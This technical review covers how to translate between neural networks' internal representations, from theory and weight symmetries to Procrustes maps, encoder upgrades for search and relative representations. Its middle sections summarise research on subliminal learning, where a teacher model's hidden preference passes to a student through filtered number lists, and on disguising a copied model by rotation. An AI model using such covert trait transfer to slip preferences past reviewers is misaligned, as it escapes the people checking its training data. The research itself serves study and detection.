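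In two dimensions, the construction places the output vectors g(y) around a circle, and each input's vector points almost straight at its most likely output. The second network has the same outputs in a different order around the circle, and each input's vector moves with its most likely output. The vector for a photograph of a truck still points at "truck", but the second most likely output is now "horse" instead of "ship". The networks therefore disagree mainly about the unlikely outputs. Lengthening the output vectors makes those outputs even less likely, while the inputs' vectors stay where they are. As the length increased from 3 to 18, the KL divergence between the two networks fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, and the average canonical correlation never rose above 0.001.

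KL divergence changes little when two networks disagree about improbable outputs, but the proof depends on the probabilities of those outputs as much as on those of likely ones. Nielsen and colleagues therefore define a stricter distance, based on the variance of differences in log-probability. If two networks are within ε of each other by this distance, the dissimilarity of their representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of coordinates and dissimilarity runs from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no relation). For a model with 4,096 coordinates, this bound is below 1 only if ε is below about 0.00012, so it offers no practical guarantee for language models.

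It is less clear that trained networks behave like the construction. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with only two coordinates in the last layer. In one run, trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in another, between automobiles and horses. The test losses were almost the same (1.19 and 1.18), but the canonical correlation was only 0.55. The KL divergence between the two networks was about 1.1, so their outputs also differed, despite their similar performance. With ten classes in a plane, each class has few neighbours, and chance differences in training can easily change which ones. In a synthetic task, wider networks had more similar outputs and representations. Equal benchmark scores are therefore no evidence that two models can be translated, but there is little evidence that large models differ as much as the construction allows.

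### The same starting weights

Two layers can be linearly related without the same coordinate having the same role in both. In the simplest example, from Roeder and colleagues, swapping two units of a hidden layer, together with their incoming and outgoing connections, changes the weights but not the function the network computes. The rotations described earlier cancel only where the next step is a matrix multiplication. Where a layer applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, most rotations no longer cancel, but reorderings still do. Even a layer of ten units has about 3.6 million orderings, and the random starting weights largely determine which one training produces.

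Averaging the weights of two networks that compute the same function can fail if their units are ordered differently. For example, the network relu(x) − relu(−x), where relu(z) is z for positive z and 0 otherwise, always outputs x. Its two units have incoming weights 1 and −1 and outgoing weights 1 and −1. Swapping the units changes the incoming weights to −1 and 1 and the outgoing weights to −1 and 1, but the output is still x. Averaging the two networks weight by weight makes every weight zero, so the output is zero for every x.

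Two networks are linearly mode connected if every blend of their weights, (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂ for t between 0 and 1, performs about as well as they do. The two tiny networks fail this test badly. Frankle and colleagues found in 2019 that networks with a common starting point can pass it even if they are trained on the data in different orders. In *Git Re-Basin* (2022), Ainsworth and colleagues showed that separately trained networks can also be linearly mode connected once the units of one are reordered to match those of the other.

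A fine-tuned copy starts from weights in which the units already have their roles, and fine-tuning usually changes them little. A popular method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, even limits the change by design. As Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe it, LoRA freezes each weight matrix W₀ and adds a product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

Here r is the rank and α sets the strength. With r = 8 in a layer 896 units wide, the addition can move the layer's output along only 8 of its 896 directions. The copy's hidden states are then usually the original's plus a modest shift, so little translation is needed. Three sentence encoders built on BERT, an older Google model, match almost perfectly without a translator. None of this is guaranteed, because small changes add up over many layers, long fine-tuning can change the weights a lot, and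 linear mode connectivity concerns performance, not hidden states.

### Subliminal learning

A strange side effect of training one model on another's output suggests how much can depend on common weights. Cloud and colleagues reported it in 2025 under the name subliminal learning. The basic experiment has four steps:

1. Instruct a language model, the teacher, to love owls.
2. Have it continue lists of random numbers, and discard every answer that contains anything else.
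3. Train a fresh copy of the same base model, the student, on about 10,000 of these answers, without the instruction.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal, and compare it with a control student that learned from an uninstructed teacher's numbers.

The student names owls more often than the control does, although it was fine-tuned only on numbers. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley et al., 2026), which shares three authors with the original study, reports that the preference did not pass between models with different bases, such as from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

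Cloud and colleagues explain this by shared starting weights. In a simplified version of their argument, the student starts from base weights θ₀ and the teacher has weights θ₀ + Δ, where Δ is small. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how the outputs respond to each weight. One step of gradient descent on the squared difference moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The dot product of this step with Δ is η‖JΔ‖², which is never negative. So the student moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the input is about. The argument fails if the student starts from different weights, because it then has a different J and its outputs differ from the teacher's for many reasons besides Δ.

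Later work reproduced the effect when teacher and student shared a base model, but not for every base model. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) found it in Qwen2.5-7B. A control student named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 0.06% of answers, while the student of a teacher that favoured Trump did so in about 78%. The effect was weaker in Gemma3-4B and almost absent in Ministral-8B. Nief and colleagues didn't find it in Llama 3.1. In Qwen, it depended heavily on the instructions given before the question. One student named wolves in 50.4% of answers with the default instructions used in its training, but in 12.9% without them. Before training, the figure was 8.9%.

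Dubiński and colleagues showed that skills can also pass from teacher to student. Their teacher had learned to predict the outputs of a small random neural network. After training on the teacher's probabilities for unrelated text, a student's predictions explained 38% of the variance in those outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for the best linear guess. A student trained only on the words the teacher chose explained none of the variance. As in Nielsen's theory, a model's probabilities for the less likely words hold information that its top choices don't.

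*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, published in August 2026, argues that subliminal learning requires shared starting weights. Two months later, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer without them. They used two open model families, Pythia and OLMo, and counted a student as successful if it named the target animal with a higher probability than any control student. The table gives median gains for successful students only, so it overstates the typical effect.

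| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same starting weights, different training texts | 37% | 2.1 |
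| OLMo, different starting weights, same training texts | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

The strict claim is therefore wrong, but starting two networks from the same pretrained weights still helps translation a lot. Starting them from the same random weights helps much less. In OLMo it didn't help at all, so long pretraining on different texts can apparently erase any benefit of a shared random start.

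Transfer between unrelated models may not depend on coordinates. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with independent draws that matched only how often it used each number. This kept 40–92% of the transfer within a model in Pythia and 5–36% in OLMo. Two models trained on similar texts might link the same numbers with the same words, and frequencies alone would then carry a preference. In another experiment, students learned from the teacher's probabilities for the most likely tokens. When Tang and colleagues left animal names out of the comparison, almost none of the preference passed from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M, but some still passed within Pythia-160M. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also notes that transfer between models is possible when the teacher answers a broad range of questions, where the answers can carry more ordinary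 meaning.

Researchers also disagree about whether the effect is an artefact of LoRA. Nief and colleagues found that it peaked at intermediate ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights. But Tang and colleagues got transfer when they trained all the weights of Pythia-160M, so LoRA isn't necessary, at least in small models.

### Conventions learned after pretraining

In many planned systems, agents built on the same pretrained model learn to send each other vectors. Marincat (2026), in *Portable Semantics, Private Dialects*, tested whether sharing that model is enough for agents from separately trained groups to interpret each other's vectors. Each of six groups had four copies of a frozen Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct that shared one rank-8 LoRA adapter. The groups did arithmetic modulo 17. One copy read a starting value, each later copy read an operation to apply, and the copies passed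 the result along in a packet of two 896-dimensional vectors. Within a group, a packet could be swapped for one carrying the same value from another problem at least 94% of the time.

Marincat then put packets from one group into another and checked whether the answer followed from the value in the packet. Guessing would be right 5.9% of the time. The six groups make 30 ordered pairs. In two pairs, both groups started with the same weights in the parts they trained but saw the data in different orders.

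One of these pairs was perfectly interchangeable in both directions. The other was right in most cases, but its worst test conditions scored 87.5% in one direction and 75% in the other, below the 90% Marincat had required in advance. All 26 directions between groups with different starting weights failed, with an average accuracy of 4.1%. Marincat also fitted maps on nine of the 17 values and tested them on the other eight. Average accuracy was 35.6% with a rotation, 19.9% with an affine map and 10.3% with a small neural network, and no direction passed with any map.

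The failure without a map is solid evidence, but the failure of the maps is weaker evidence because they were fitted on only nine values. On those nine, the rotations scored 99.8% even at places in the relay that they had not been fitted on. Nine values can determine only a few of the space's hundreds of directions, so if the other eight values use further directions, the fit doesn't determine how to map them. A rotation still did six times better than chance, which suggests that the codes share some structure. Marincat doesn't claim that translating them is impossible.

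Common pretraining therefore did not give the groups a common convention. The frozen Qwen was identical in every group, but the modules that wrote and read the packets were trained from scratch, and the coordinates they learned depended on their starting weights. Even the same starting weights were not always enough. In a later comparison, Marincat exchanged packets between two groups that had started identically and seen the same problems in the same order, but in one group every copy could read all the text, with each passage labeled "mine" or "other". Accuracy was 4–8% at the first two handovers, and at the last it was 57% in one direction and 31% in the other. Part of this failure was unrelated to coordinates, because packets from the group that could read all the text didn't transfer reliably between its own problems either.

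This is one author's study of one toy task, and it tested only two starting points with more than one data order. Still, it suggests that training the packet modules once and freezing them in every copy could help keep agents interchangeable. Whether this works depends on what the modules have learned. Marincat froze them in two of the six groups, and the adapter could still learn a new set of instructions. In a different group, where every copy could read all the text during training, accuracy stayed close to chance with the modules frozen but reached 86% with fresh ones.

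### Telling whether two models share weights

A shared family name is poor evidence that two models share weights. Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M differ in width and number of layers, so one can't be a fine-tuned copy of the other. In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, Zhang and Xin (2026) fitted a linear map between these two models that reached an average cosine of 0.97. But when the translated vectors replaced the larger model's hidden states, its accuracy on a set of questions fell from 8.8% to 0.3%, or to 0.8% after a correction for length. Putting the larger model's own states back in the same way did not reduce its accuracy.

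Models can also be related in ways their labels don't show. Tang and colleagues discovered that some published Pythia models, supposedly trained from different starting weights, had started from the same ones, so the team had to retrain the models for their experiment. Developers often release a fine-tuned version of another company's model under a new name.

With access to the hidden states, one can check for shared weights by comparing coordinates without fitting anything:

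1. Run a few thousand texts through both models, which must have the same width, and take the hidden states at the same layer and the same place in the text.
2. Subtract each coordinate's average and divide by its standard deviation, so that massive activations don't dominate.
3. Correlate coordinate 1 with coordinate 1, coordinate 2 with coordinate 2 and so on, and average the results.
4. Shuffle the order of one model's coordinates and repeat, to see what unrelated coordinates would score.

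A fine-tuned copy should score far above the shuffled baseline, often close to 1, and an independently trained model should not. The positions of the massive activations are an even quicker clue, since unrelated models have them in different coordinates. CKA and neighbour overlap can't establish shared ancestry, because they ignore the order of the coordinates and can be high for models with no common ancestor.

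A low score doesn't prove independence, because someone may have rotated a copy to disguise it, as *Independence Tests for Language Models* warns. If the copy was only rotated, fitting a rotation between the two models would reveal it, because the fit would be nearly exact, which is very unlikely for separately trained models. Further training after the rotation would weaken this evidence. Subliminal learning would be an unreliable test for a model that is available only through a paid interface, without hidden states, because Ministral shows almost no effect even with itself as the teacher, and Pythia can pass a preference to OLMo.

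## Fitting a translator from matched examples

Many translators are just a matrix, which a laptop can fit in seconds from a few thousand paired examples. Preparing the examples and testing the result take more care than the fit. The whole procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a layer in each model.
2. Run the same texts through both models.
3. If the vectors are hidden states, find the positions where both models have read the same text.
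4. Centre and rescale both sets of vectors.
5. Choose a class of map and fit it.
6. Test it on pairs from a source that contributed nothing to the fit.

### Layers, texts and positions

For sentence encoders, the layer used is the output. For hidden states, the usual choice is to pair layers at the same relative depth. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) paired layer 20 of the 26 in Gemma 2 2B with layer 33 of the 42 in Gemma 2 9B, both a little over three quarters of the way up. But a layer need not have a single counterpart. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) learned which layers of one model correspond to which layers of the other, and used this to transfer steering vectors, which are directions added to hidden states to change a model's behaviour. The learned correspondence performed best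 by a wide margin on all three datasets, and relative depth came second.

Both models should receive the raw text without chat formatting, which differs between models. Dropping the first token is also sensible, because massive activations usually occur there.

Most tokenizers can output which characters each token covers, which makes the position matching described earlier simple. *CSD* (2026), a method for training one language model on another's predictions, builds a group of tokens from each tokenizer, adding the next token to whichever group ends earlier in the text until both end at the same character.

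*Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer* (2025) gives the example of "formula", which one tokenizer splits into "for", "m" and "ula" and another into "form" and "ula". Both tokenizers have a boundary after "form" and another at the end of the word, so the hidden state at "m" is matched with the one at "form", and the states at the two "ula" tokens are matched with each other. The state at "for" has no match because the second tokenizer has no boundary there.

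Offsets can mislead because, as *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) notes, tokenizers may attach spaces to neighbouring tokens or merge characters differently depending on context. It therefore rebuilds the tokenization word by word, compares it with the tokenization of the full text, and discards everything after the first disagreement. Some tokenizers also split characters that take several bytes. *SharedSAE*, which compares decoded text, lost five Khmer phrases, a Hebrew word with vowel points and a Lao royal name for this reason. Counting in bytes, as *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) does, avoids this problem.

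When tokens overlap only partly, *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) splits a token's log-probability in proportion to the overlap. Splitting makes sense for log-probabilities because they add up over a text, but hidden states don't add up this way, so a translator should be fitted only on tokens that match exactly.

### Centring, rescaling and whitening

Maiorca and colleagues subtract each coordinate's average and divide by its standard deviation before fitting. Afterwards they reverse this with the target's statistics, so that the receiver gets vectors on the scale it expects. With averages μ, standard deviations σ and a fitted matrix R, the complete translator is

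T(x) = μ_Y + σ_Y · R((x − μ_X) / σ_X)

where multiplication and division by σ go coordinate by coordinate. All four statistics must come from the fitting pairs alone, or the test examples leak into the fit. If R is a rotation, T as a whole generally isn't one, because the two rescalings stretch coordinates by different amounts.

The hidden states of two models with shared ancestry can be scaled by the same set of standard deviations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) divides the hidden states of a base model and its successor by the base model's standard deviations to compare directions in a single coordinate system.

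Scaling every vector to length 1 is simpler but discards the original lengths. This does no harm if the receiver compares vectors only by angle. On TREC, a set of questions sorted by type, the accuracy of Maiorca and colleagues' least-squares map fell from 0.74 with standard scaling to 0.44 with unit lengths, though their affine map stayed at 0.82.

Whitening goes further than rescaling by also removing correlations between coordinates. If C_X is the covariance matrix of the source vectors, the whitened vector is C_X^(−1/2)(x − μ_X). Suppose the two spaces are related exactly by an invertible affine map, y = Ax + b. Then C_Y = A C_X Aᵀ, and the matrix linking the whitened vectors is Q = C_Y^(−1/2) A C_X^(1/2). Multiplying out gives QQᵀ = C_Y^(−1/2) (A C_X Aᵀ) C_Y^(−1/2) = I, so Q is orthogonal. Whitening therefore reduces an affine problem to finding a rotation or reflection. However, it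 also gives directions with very little variance, which may be mostly noise, as much weight as the others. With fewer pairs than coordinates, C_X has no inverse, and the usual fix is to add a small constant to its diagonal.

### Finding the best rotation

Let the columns of X hold the prepared source vectors and the same columns of Y their partners. The orthogonal Procrustes problem asks for the orthogonal matrix Q that minimises ‖QX − Y‖². Schönemann published the solution in 1966:

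1. Expanding the square gives ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(QXYᵀ), where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Q changes no lengths, so only the last term depends on it, and the task is to maximise tr(QXYᵀ).
2. The singular value decomposition writes YXᵀ as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal with entries σᵢ that are never negative. Substituting and reordering gives tr(QXYᵀ) = tr(ZΣ) = Σᵢ zᵢᵢσᵢ, with Z = UᵀQV.
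3. Z is a product of orthogonal matrices, so it is orthogonal and none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is therefore largest when Z is the identity matrix, which means Q = UVᵀ.

Take the points (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). A 90-degree anticlockwise rotation sends them to (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (1, −1). Both sets already average to zero. Then

YXᵀ = [−1 −2; 2 1]

with rows separated by a semicolon. Its singular values are 3 and 1. The columns of V are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, and those of U are (−1, 1)/√2 and (1, 1)/√2. Multiplying gives

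UVᵀ = [0 −1; 1 0]

which sends (x, y) to (−y, x), the rotation that produced the data. If one space is also larger than the other, the best scale factor is the sum of the singular values divided by ‖X‖². Here it is 4/4 = 1, and if every target point were twice as far from the origin it would be 8/4 = 2.

Spaces with different numbers of coordinates need zero-padding first.

The fit of the best rotation depends on how closely the dot products in the two spaces match. *When Embedding Models Meet* (Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the dot products differ by δ (root mean square over all pairs of inputs), the average squared distance left after the rotation is at most √(2D)·δ, where D is the number of coordinates. With 768 coordinates and vectors of length 1, guaranteeing an average cosine of 0.9 requires a δ of about 0.005. For two unrelated sets of random vectors,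 δ is still only about 0.05, which gives a bound of 2, the squared distance between vectors at right angles. The theorem therefore guarantees little unless the dot products match very closely. The real encoders that Maystre and colleagues tested did much better than this worst case.

### Affine maps and small networks

Ridge regression fits an affine map Ax + b by minimising the squared error plus a penalty λ‖A‖² that keeps the matrix small. For centred data the solution is

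A = YXᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹

and the added vector is b = μ_Y − Aμ_X. Held-out pairs determine λ. A rectangular matrix has no inverse, so *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fits the reverse map separately.

The same study also explains how to translate steering vectors and probes. A steering vector is a difference between hidden states, so b cancels and only the matrix A applies. A probe is a linear classifier that reads hidden states. Using model A's probe w on model B means mapping B's state h back to model A's space with the reverse matrix M, then taking w · (Mh). This equals (Mᵀw) · h, so the translated probe is Mᵀw. The two rules give the same vector for a rotation, but not for a general matrix.

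A small neural network can also learn a nonlinear translation. *Drift-Adapter* uses g(x) = x + W₂φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where φ is a nonlinear function and the hidden layer has 256 units. Because the network adds its correction to x, the two spaces must have the same number of coordinates, or the shorter vectors must be padded.

| Map | Adjustable numbers for 768 coordinates | When to prefer it |
| --- | --- | --- |
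| Rotation or reflection | 294,528 | Few pairs, or the source's distances must survive |
| Affine with ridge penalty | 590,592 | Several times more pairs than coordinates, or spaces that differ in width or stretch |
| Network with 256 hidden units | 394,240 | Tens of thousands of pairs, and only if it beats the affine map on held-out pairs |

When there are fewer matched pairs than coordinates, as in Marincat's test, the pairs don't determine how to map some directions. The rotation maps those directions arbitrarily, while the ridge map sends them to zero, which is usually the safer error. Maystre and colleagues found that the gains from adding pairs levelled off at about 10,000 pairs.

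Studies disagree on whether the extra freedom of an affine map helps. In Maystre and colleagues' search tests, a rotation consistently beat an unrestricted matrix when the new query encoder was stronger than the old one. *When the Bill Falls* tested ten pairs of text encoders and found the affine map best on six and the rotation best on three. Its affine map was fitted with a ridge penalty and Maystre's unrestricted matrix was not, which may explain some of the disagreement. A small network initialized from the affine solution had recall within 0.025 of the affine map's, so adding nonlinearity made little difference.

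### The 2023 demonstration and what followed

Maiorca and colleagues' 2023 study made simple maps a standard tool for recombining frozen networks. They used roughly as many pairs as coordinates and averaged over all combinations of several encoders, each with its own linear classifier. Their accuracy on four tasks beyond the two described earlier was:

| Task | Own encoder | Other encoder, no map | Least squares | Affine | Rotation |
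| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 0.76 | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.88 | 0.15 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| TREC (types of question) | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia topics) | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

The added vector probably doesn't explain the gap between the least-squares and affine columns, because both sets of vectors already had an average of zero, which makes the best added vector zero too. Maiorca and colleagues also solved for the least-squares map exactly but fitted the affine map by gradient descent, which tends to avoid extreme solutions. Exact least squares is most unstable when there are about as many pairs as coordinates, and the standard remedy is a ridge penalty.

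The maps also connected text and images. On a set of news items with photographs, some classifiers trained on image vectors did better with translated text vectors than with the original image vectors. In autoencoders, which compress an image into a vector and then rebuild it, mapping vectors from one training run to another cut the reconstruction error on CIFAR-10 from 0.34 to 0.05 or 0.06. The affine map brought the vectors slightly closer to their targets than the rotation did, and Maiorca and colleagues concluded that such spaces differ by more than a rotation.

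Later work has mostly extended these maps rather than replaced them. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) collects fourteen follow-up and related methods, including one from 2024 that aligns the spectral structure of the two spaces instead of their coordinates. Most recent studies still fit a rotation or an affine map but test it on something harder than a small classifier. Gorbett and Jana, for example, fit and test maps between commercial embedding services and between the output layers of language models.

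### Replacing the encoder behind a search index

Of the tests with a clear practical use, search is the hardest. A translator that maps new queries into the old encoder's space lets a company postpone re-encoding its documents.

*Drift-Adapter* (2025) replaced the encoder MiniLM with MPNet, fitted maps on 20,000 pairs and searched databases of a million items. On AG News, the rotation scored 97.4% and the small network 99.2%. The scores fell to 58.7% and 71.5% when the old vectors were instead averages of GloVe word vectors, a much older technique.

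There are good reasons to doubt the high figures. They measure the share of the new encoder's ten nearest items that the translated query finds, but the translator is trained to reproduce the old encoder's vector for the query. A perfect translator would therefore return the old encoder's nearest items, and could score 99% only if the two encoders agreed on almost all of them. In *When the Bill Falls*, between 11% and 29% of the new encoder's ten nearest passages were not among the old encoder's nearest fifty. *Drift-Adapter* also reports a score of 65% without a translator, whereas Maystre and colleagues found that search across unaligned encoders fails almost completely. The AG News training set has only 120,000 articles, so a database of a million items sampled from it must be full of duplicates.

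The estimated savings are also inconsistent. One table in *Drift-Adapter* lists about 100 GPU-hours for re-encoding a million items and half a GPU-hour for the translator. Another lists half an hour to one hour for the same re-encoding, which would leave almost no saving. The estimate for re-encoding a billion items is three to six GPU-weeks, so a translator could save a lot at that size.

*When the Bill Falls* used a better measure, Recall@10, which is the share of documents judged relevant to a query that appear in the top ten results. It also compared each translator with continuing to use the old encoder. The table gives recall as a percentage of the new encoder's recall. The last row uses 45,773 pieces of program code, and the other rows use a million text passages.

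| Old → new encoder | Old encoder alone | Rotation | Affine | Small network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniLM → bge-base | 94.7 | 47 | 64 | 63 |
| MiniLM → e5-base | 94.8 | 6 | 64 | 63 |
| bge-small → bge-base | 98.3 | 78 | 73 | 72 |
| bge-base → Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 97.1 | 86 | 86 | 85 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B → 8B | 95.4 | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| CodeSage small → base | 99.9 | 99 | 99 | 98 |

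On 14 of 15 pairs, every translator gave worse search results than keeping the old encoder. The exception was a pair of Qwen3 embedding models of different sizes, where the best translator raised recall by 0.004, about a tenth of the gain from the full upgrade.

A better stopgap is to retrieve 50 candidates for each query from the old index, then use the new encoder to encode any it hasn't already encoded and rank them all. For MiniLM and bge-base, recall was within 0.0023 of the new encoder's after encoding 26% of the passages. Encoding 50 passages took 31–187 milliseconds on one graphics card, depending on the encoder, while a translator takes microseconds. If that delay is unacceptable, the old encoder can keep serving queries while the new vectors are computed in the background. Parts of the old index may also be reusable. *Standardized Tolerance for Adaptive Reuse and Repair* (2026)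 keeps links between documents that are still neighbours in the new space, which speeds up building the new index but still requires a new vector for every document.

A translator makes more sense when the old encoder is poor or no longer available. When Maystre and colleagues kept the old document vectors and upgraded only the query encoder, retrieval improved substantially on two of three tasks for some pairs of encoders. If a vendor has withdrawn the old encoder, a translator with 64% of the new encoder's recall may be worth using until re-encoding is finished. Fitting the translator doesn't require the old encoder, although *Drift-Adapter* lists its absence as an obstacle. The database already contains the old encoder's vectors, so encoding a sample of the stored documents with the new encoder is enough to make pairs, provided the original texts still exist.

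### Signs of a bad translator

A small fitting error doesn't guarantee good retrieval. If all target vectors have length 1 and a cosine of 0.95 with their common average, a translator that always returns that average scores 0.95 but retrieves at chance. Subtracting the average before computing cosines reveals this failure. Retrieval can also be good when the error is large. In *When the Bill Falls*, the CodeSage rotation left an error larger than the target vectors but kept 98% of the new encoder's recall. Two text pairs with almost equal errors had recalls of 0.68 and 0.45.

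When a rotation does far worse than an affine map, the two spaces probably differ by a shift or uneven stretching that preprocessing should have removed. The most extreme case in the table is MiniLM and e5-base, where the rotation scores 6% and the affine map 64%. *When the Bill Falls* doesn't explain this gap, but a likely cause is that E5's vectors share a large common component, which, of the two, only the affine map can subtract.

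A translator can also have a small total error while predicting most coordinates poorly, if massive activations dominate that error. Reporting the share of variance explained for each coordinate, along with the median, reveals this.

Mapping to fewer dimensions loses information that no later step can restore. *When the Bill Falls* also tested affine maps that pass through only 64 or 128 directions. On text, the best maps kept 18–60% of the new encoder's recall with 64 directions and 37–86% with 128, so search evidently depends on many low-variance directions. *Drift-Adapter* reports 97–98% for 64 directions on its text data, which is another reason to be wary of its figures. A quick way to check for this loss is to map vectors to the smaller space and back, then measure top-1 retrieval against the originals.

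A translator may do worse on inputs unlike the pairs it was fitted on, and this is the hardest failure to notice. In *Drift-Adapter*, the queries that missed were often about rare names. In an artificial test where half the topics had changed in a more complicated way than the rest, a single network scored 0.85, while two specialised ones averaged 0.94. *Transferring Linear Features* took steering vectors that control which language a model answers in and moved them between two sizes of Gemma 2. Most languages transferred either well or badly. An average would have hidden this, so test scores should be broken down by topic and language.

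Splitting the examples randomly into fitting and test sets is too lenient, because neighbouring tokens from one document can end up in both. Holding out whole documents is the minimum, and testing on a separate source is better. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), which fits maps on vectors for individual concepts, goes further and allows no word stem to appear in both sets.

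## Describing inputs by their similarity to shared anchors

A fitted translator works for one pair of networks, and each new pair needs a new fit. Another approach is to describe inputs in terms that the networks already share. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication*, replace each input's vector with its cosine similarities to a fixed list of reference inputs, called anchors, which every network encodes for itself. If e(x) is a network's vector for input x and a₁, …, aₖ are the anchors, the relative representation of x is

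r(x) = (cos(e(x), e(a₁)), …, cos(e(x), e(aₖ)))

This method describes each input by a list of its similarities to k anchors, without fitting a map between the networks' embedding spaces. The list has k numbers whatever the width of the network, so a classifier trained on one network's lists can also be used on another's. The method still needs paired examples, because both networks have to encode the same anchors in the same order.

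### What cancels and what doesn't

This example uses the anchors (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the vector (0.6, 0.8). The table shows what happens to the vector's cosines with the anchors when the whole space changes, anchors included.

| Change | Anchors | Vector | Cosines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.60, 0.80 |
| Rotation by 90 degrees | (0, 1), (−1, 0) | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0.60, 0.80 |
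| Everything doubled | (2, 0), (0, 2) | (1.2, 1.6) | 0.60, 0.80 |
| (1, 0) added to everything | (2, 0), (1, 1) | (1.6, 0.8) | 0.89, 0.95 |
| Second axis doubled | (1, 0), (0, 2) | (0.6, 1.6) | 0.35, 0.94 |

An input's cosine similarities to the anchors stay the same when a space is rotated, reflected or uniformly rescaled. A shift does change them, but subtracting each space's average vector first removes it. The main problem is uneven stretching, such as doubling one axis, because it changes angles. Moschella and colleagues assume that two networks' spaces differ only by a change that preserves angles, but real spaces satisfy this assumption only roughly, since affine maps sometimes fit them better than rotations do.

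### The original experiments

Moschella and colleagues trained five copies of an autoencoder on each of four sets of small images, starting from different random seeds, then joined one copy's encoder to another copy's decoder. This raised the average reconstruction error from 1.6 to 100.6 with ordinary vectors, and from 2.8 to 8.2 with relative representations. They describe the improvement as up to two orders of magnitude, but the largest in their results is about 35-fold, for handwritten digits.

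They also applied classifiers to languages the classifiers had not been trained on. Four pretrained encoders each handled one language, and a classifier trained on English reviews labeled reviews as positive or negative. The anchors were either English reviews paired with their machine translations or Wikipedia sentences that exist in all four languages. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100.

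| Language of the reviews and encoder | Ordinary vectors | Translated reviews as anchors | Wikipedia sentences as anchors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 91.5 | 90.1 | 90.5 |
| Spanish | 43.7 | 82.8 | 78.5 |
| French | 54.4 | 78.5 | 70.4 |
| Japanese | 48.7 | 65.7 | 66.3 |

Outside English, ordinary vectors did no better than guessing. Relative representations kept most of the accuracy in Spanish but only a modest part of it in Japanese.

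Classifiers transferred between encoders less well when they had to make finer distinctions. A classifier trained on the relative representations of one vision transformer scored 91.9 on photographs in 20 broad classes when tested with the same encoder, and 76.8 to 84.3 with different ones. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, changing the encoder lowered the score from 78.9 to between 30.8 and 48.3.

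### Which similarity to use

Each similarity function cancels certain changes and is sensitive to others:

| Similarity to the anchors | Changes that cancel |
| --- | --- |
| Cosine | Rotation, reflection, uniform rescaling |
| Cosine after subtracting the average | The same, plus shifts |
| Straight-line distance | Rotation, reflection, shifts |
| Cosine after standardising each coordinate | Shifts, stretching along the coordinates, reordering of coordinates |
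| Cosine after whitening | Any invertible affine map |

In *Relative Representations*, García-Castellanos, Marchetti and colleagues (2024) propose standardising each coordinate by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. This repairs the stretched-axis example but gives up exact invariance to most rotations, because a rotation mixes the coordinates and changes their standard deviations. They argue that this hardly matters in spaces with many coordinates, where reordering the coordinates of a random vector can approximate the effect of any rotation. The relative error of this approximation shrinks in proportion to ln(m)/√m for m coordinates. But this is still about 0.24 for 768 coordinates, ignoring the constant, and the best reordering differs from vector to vector, so it may not preserve the cosine between an input and an anchor. A better reason to standardise language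 models' hidden states is that a few massive activations would otherwise dominate every cosine.

García-Castellanos and colleagues fine-tuned English and French encoders to predict star ratings from 1% of the reviews, with the similarity step in place during training. An English classifier on the French encoder scored an F1 of 31 with plain cosines and 50 with standardised ones, almost matching the 51 scored by the French encoder's own classifier. However, the comparison with plain cosines overstates the new method's advantage. Plain cosines reached only 24 even when the encoder and classifier were both English, against 58 for ordinary vectors, so much of the gain came from fixing a training run that had failed.

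García-Castellanos and colleagues leave open how to cancel all rotations and all rescalings at once. In theory, whitening does this, because only a rotation or reflection remains afterward, and neither changes cosine similarity. Whitening needs no additional anchors, since each network's covariance matrix can be estimated from unpaired inputs of the same kind.

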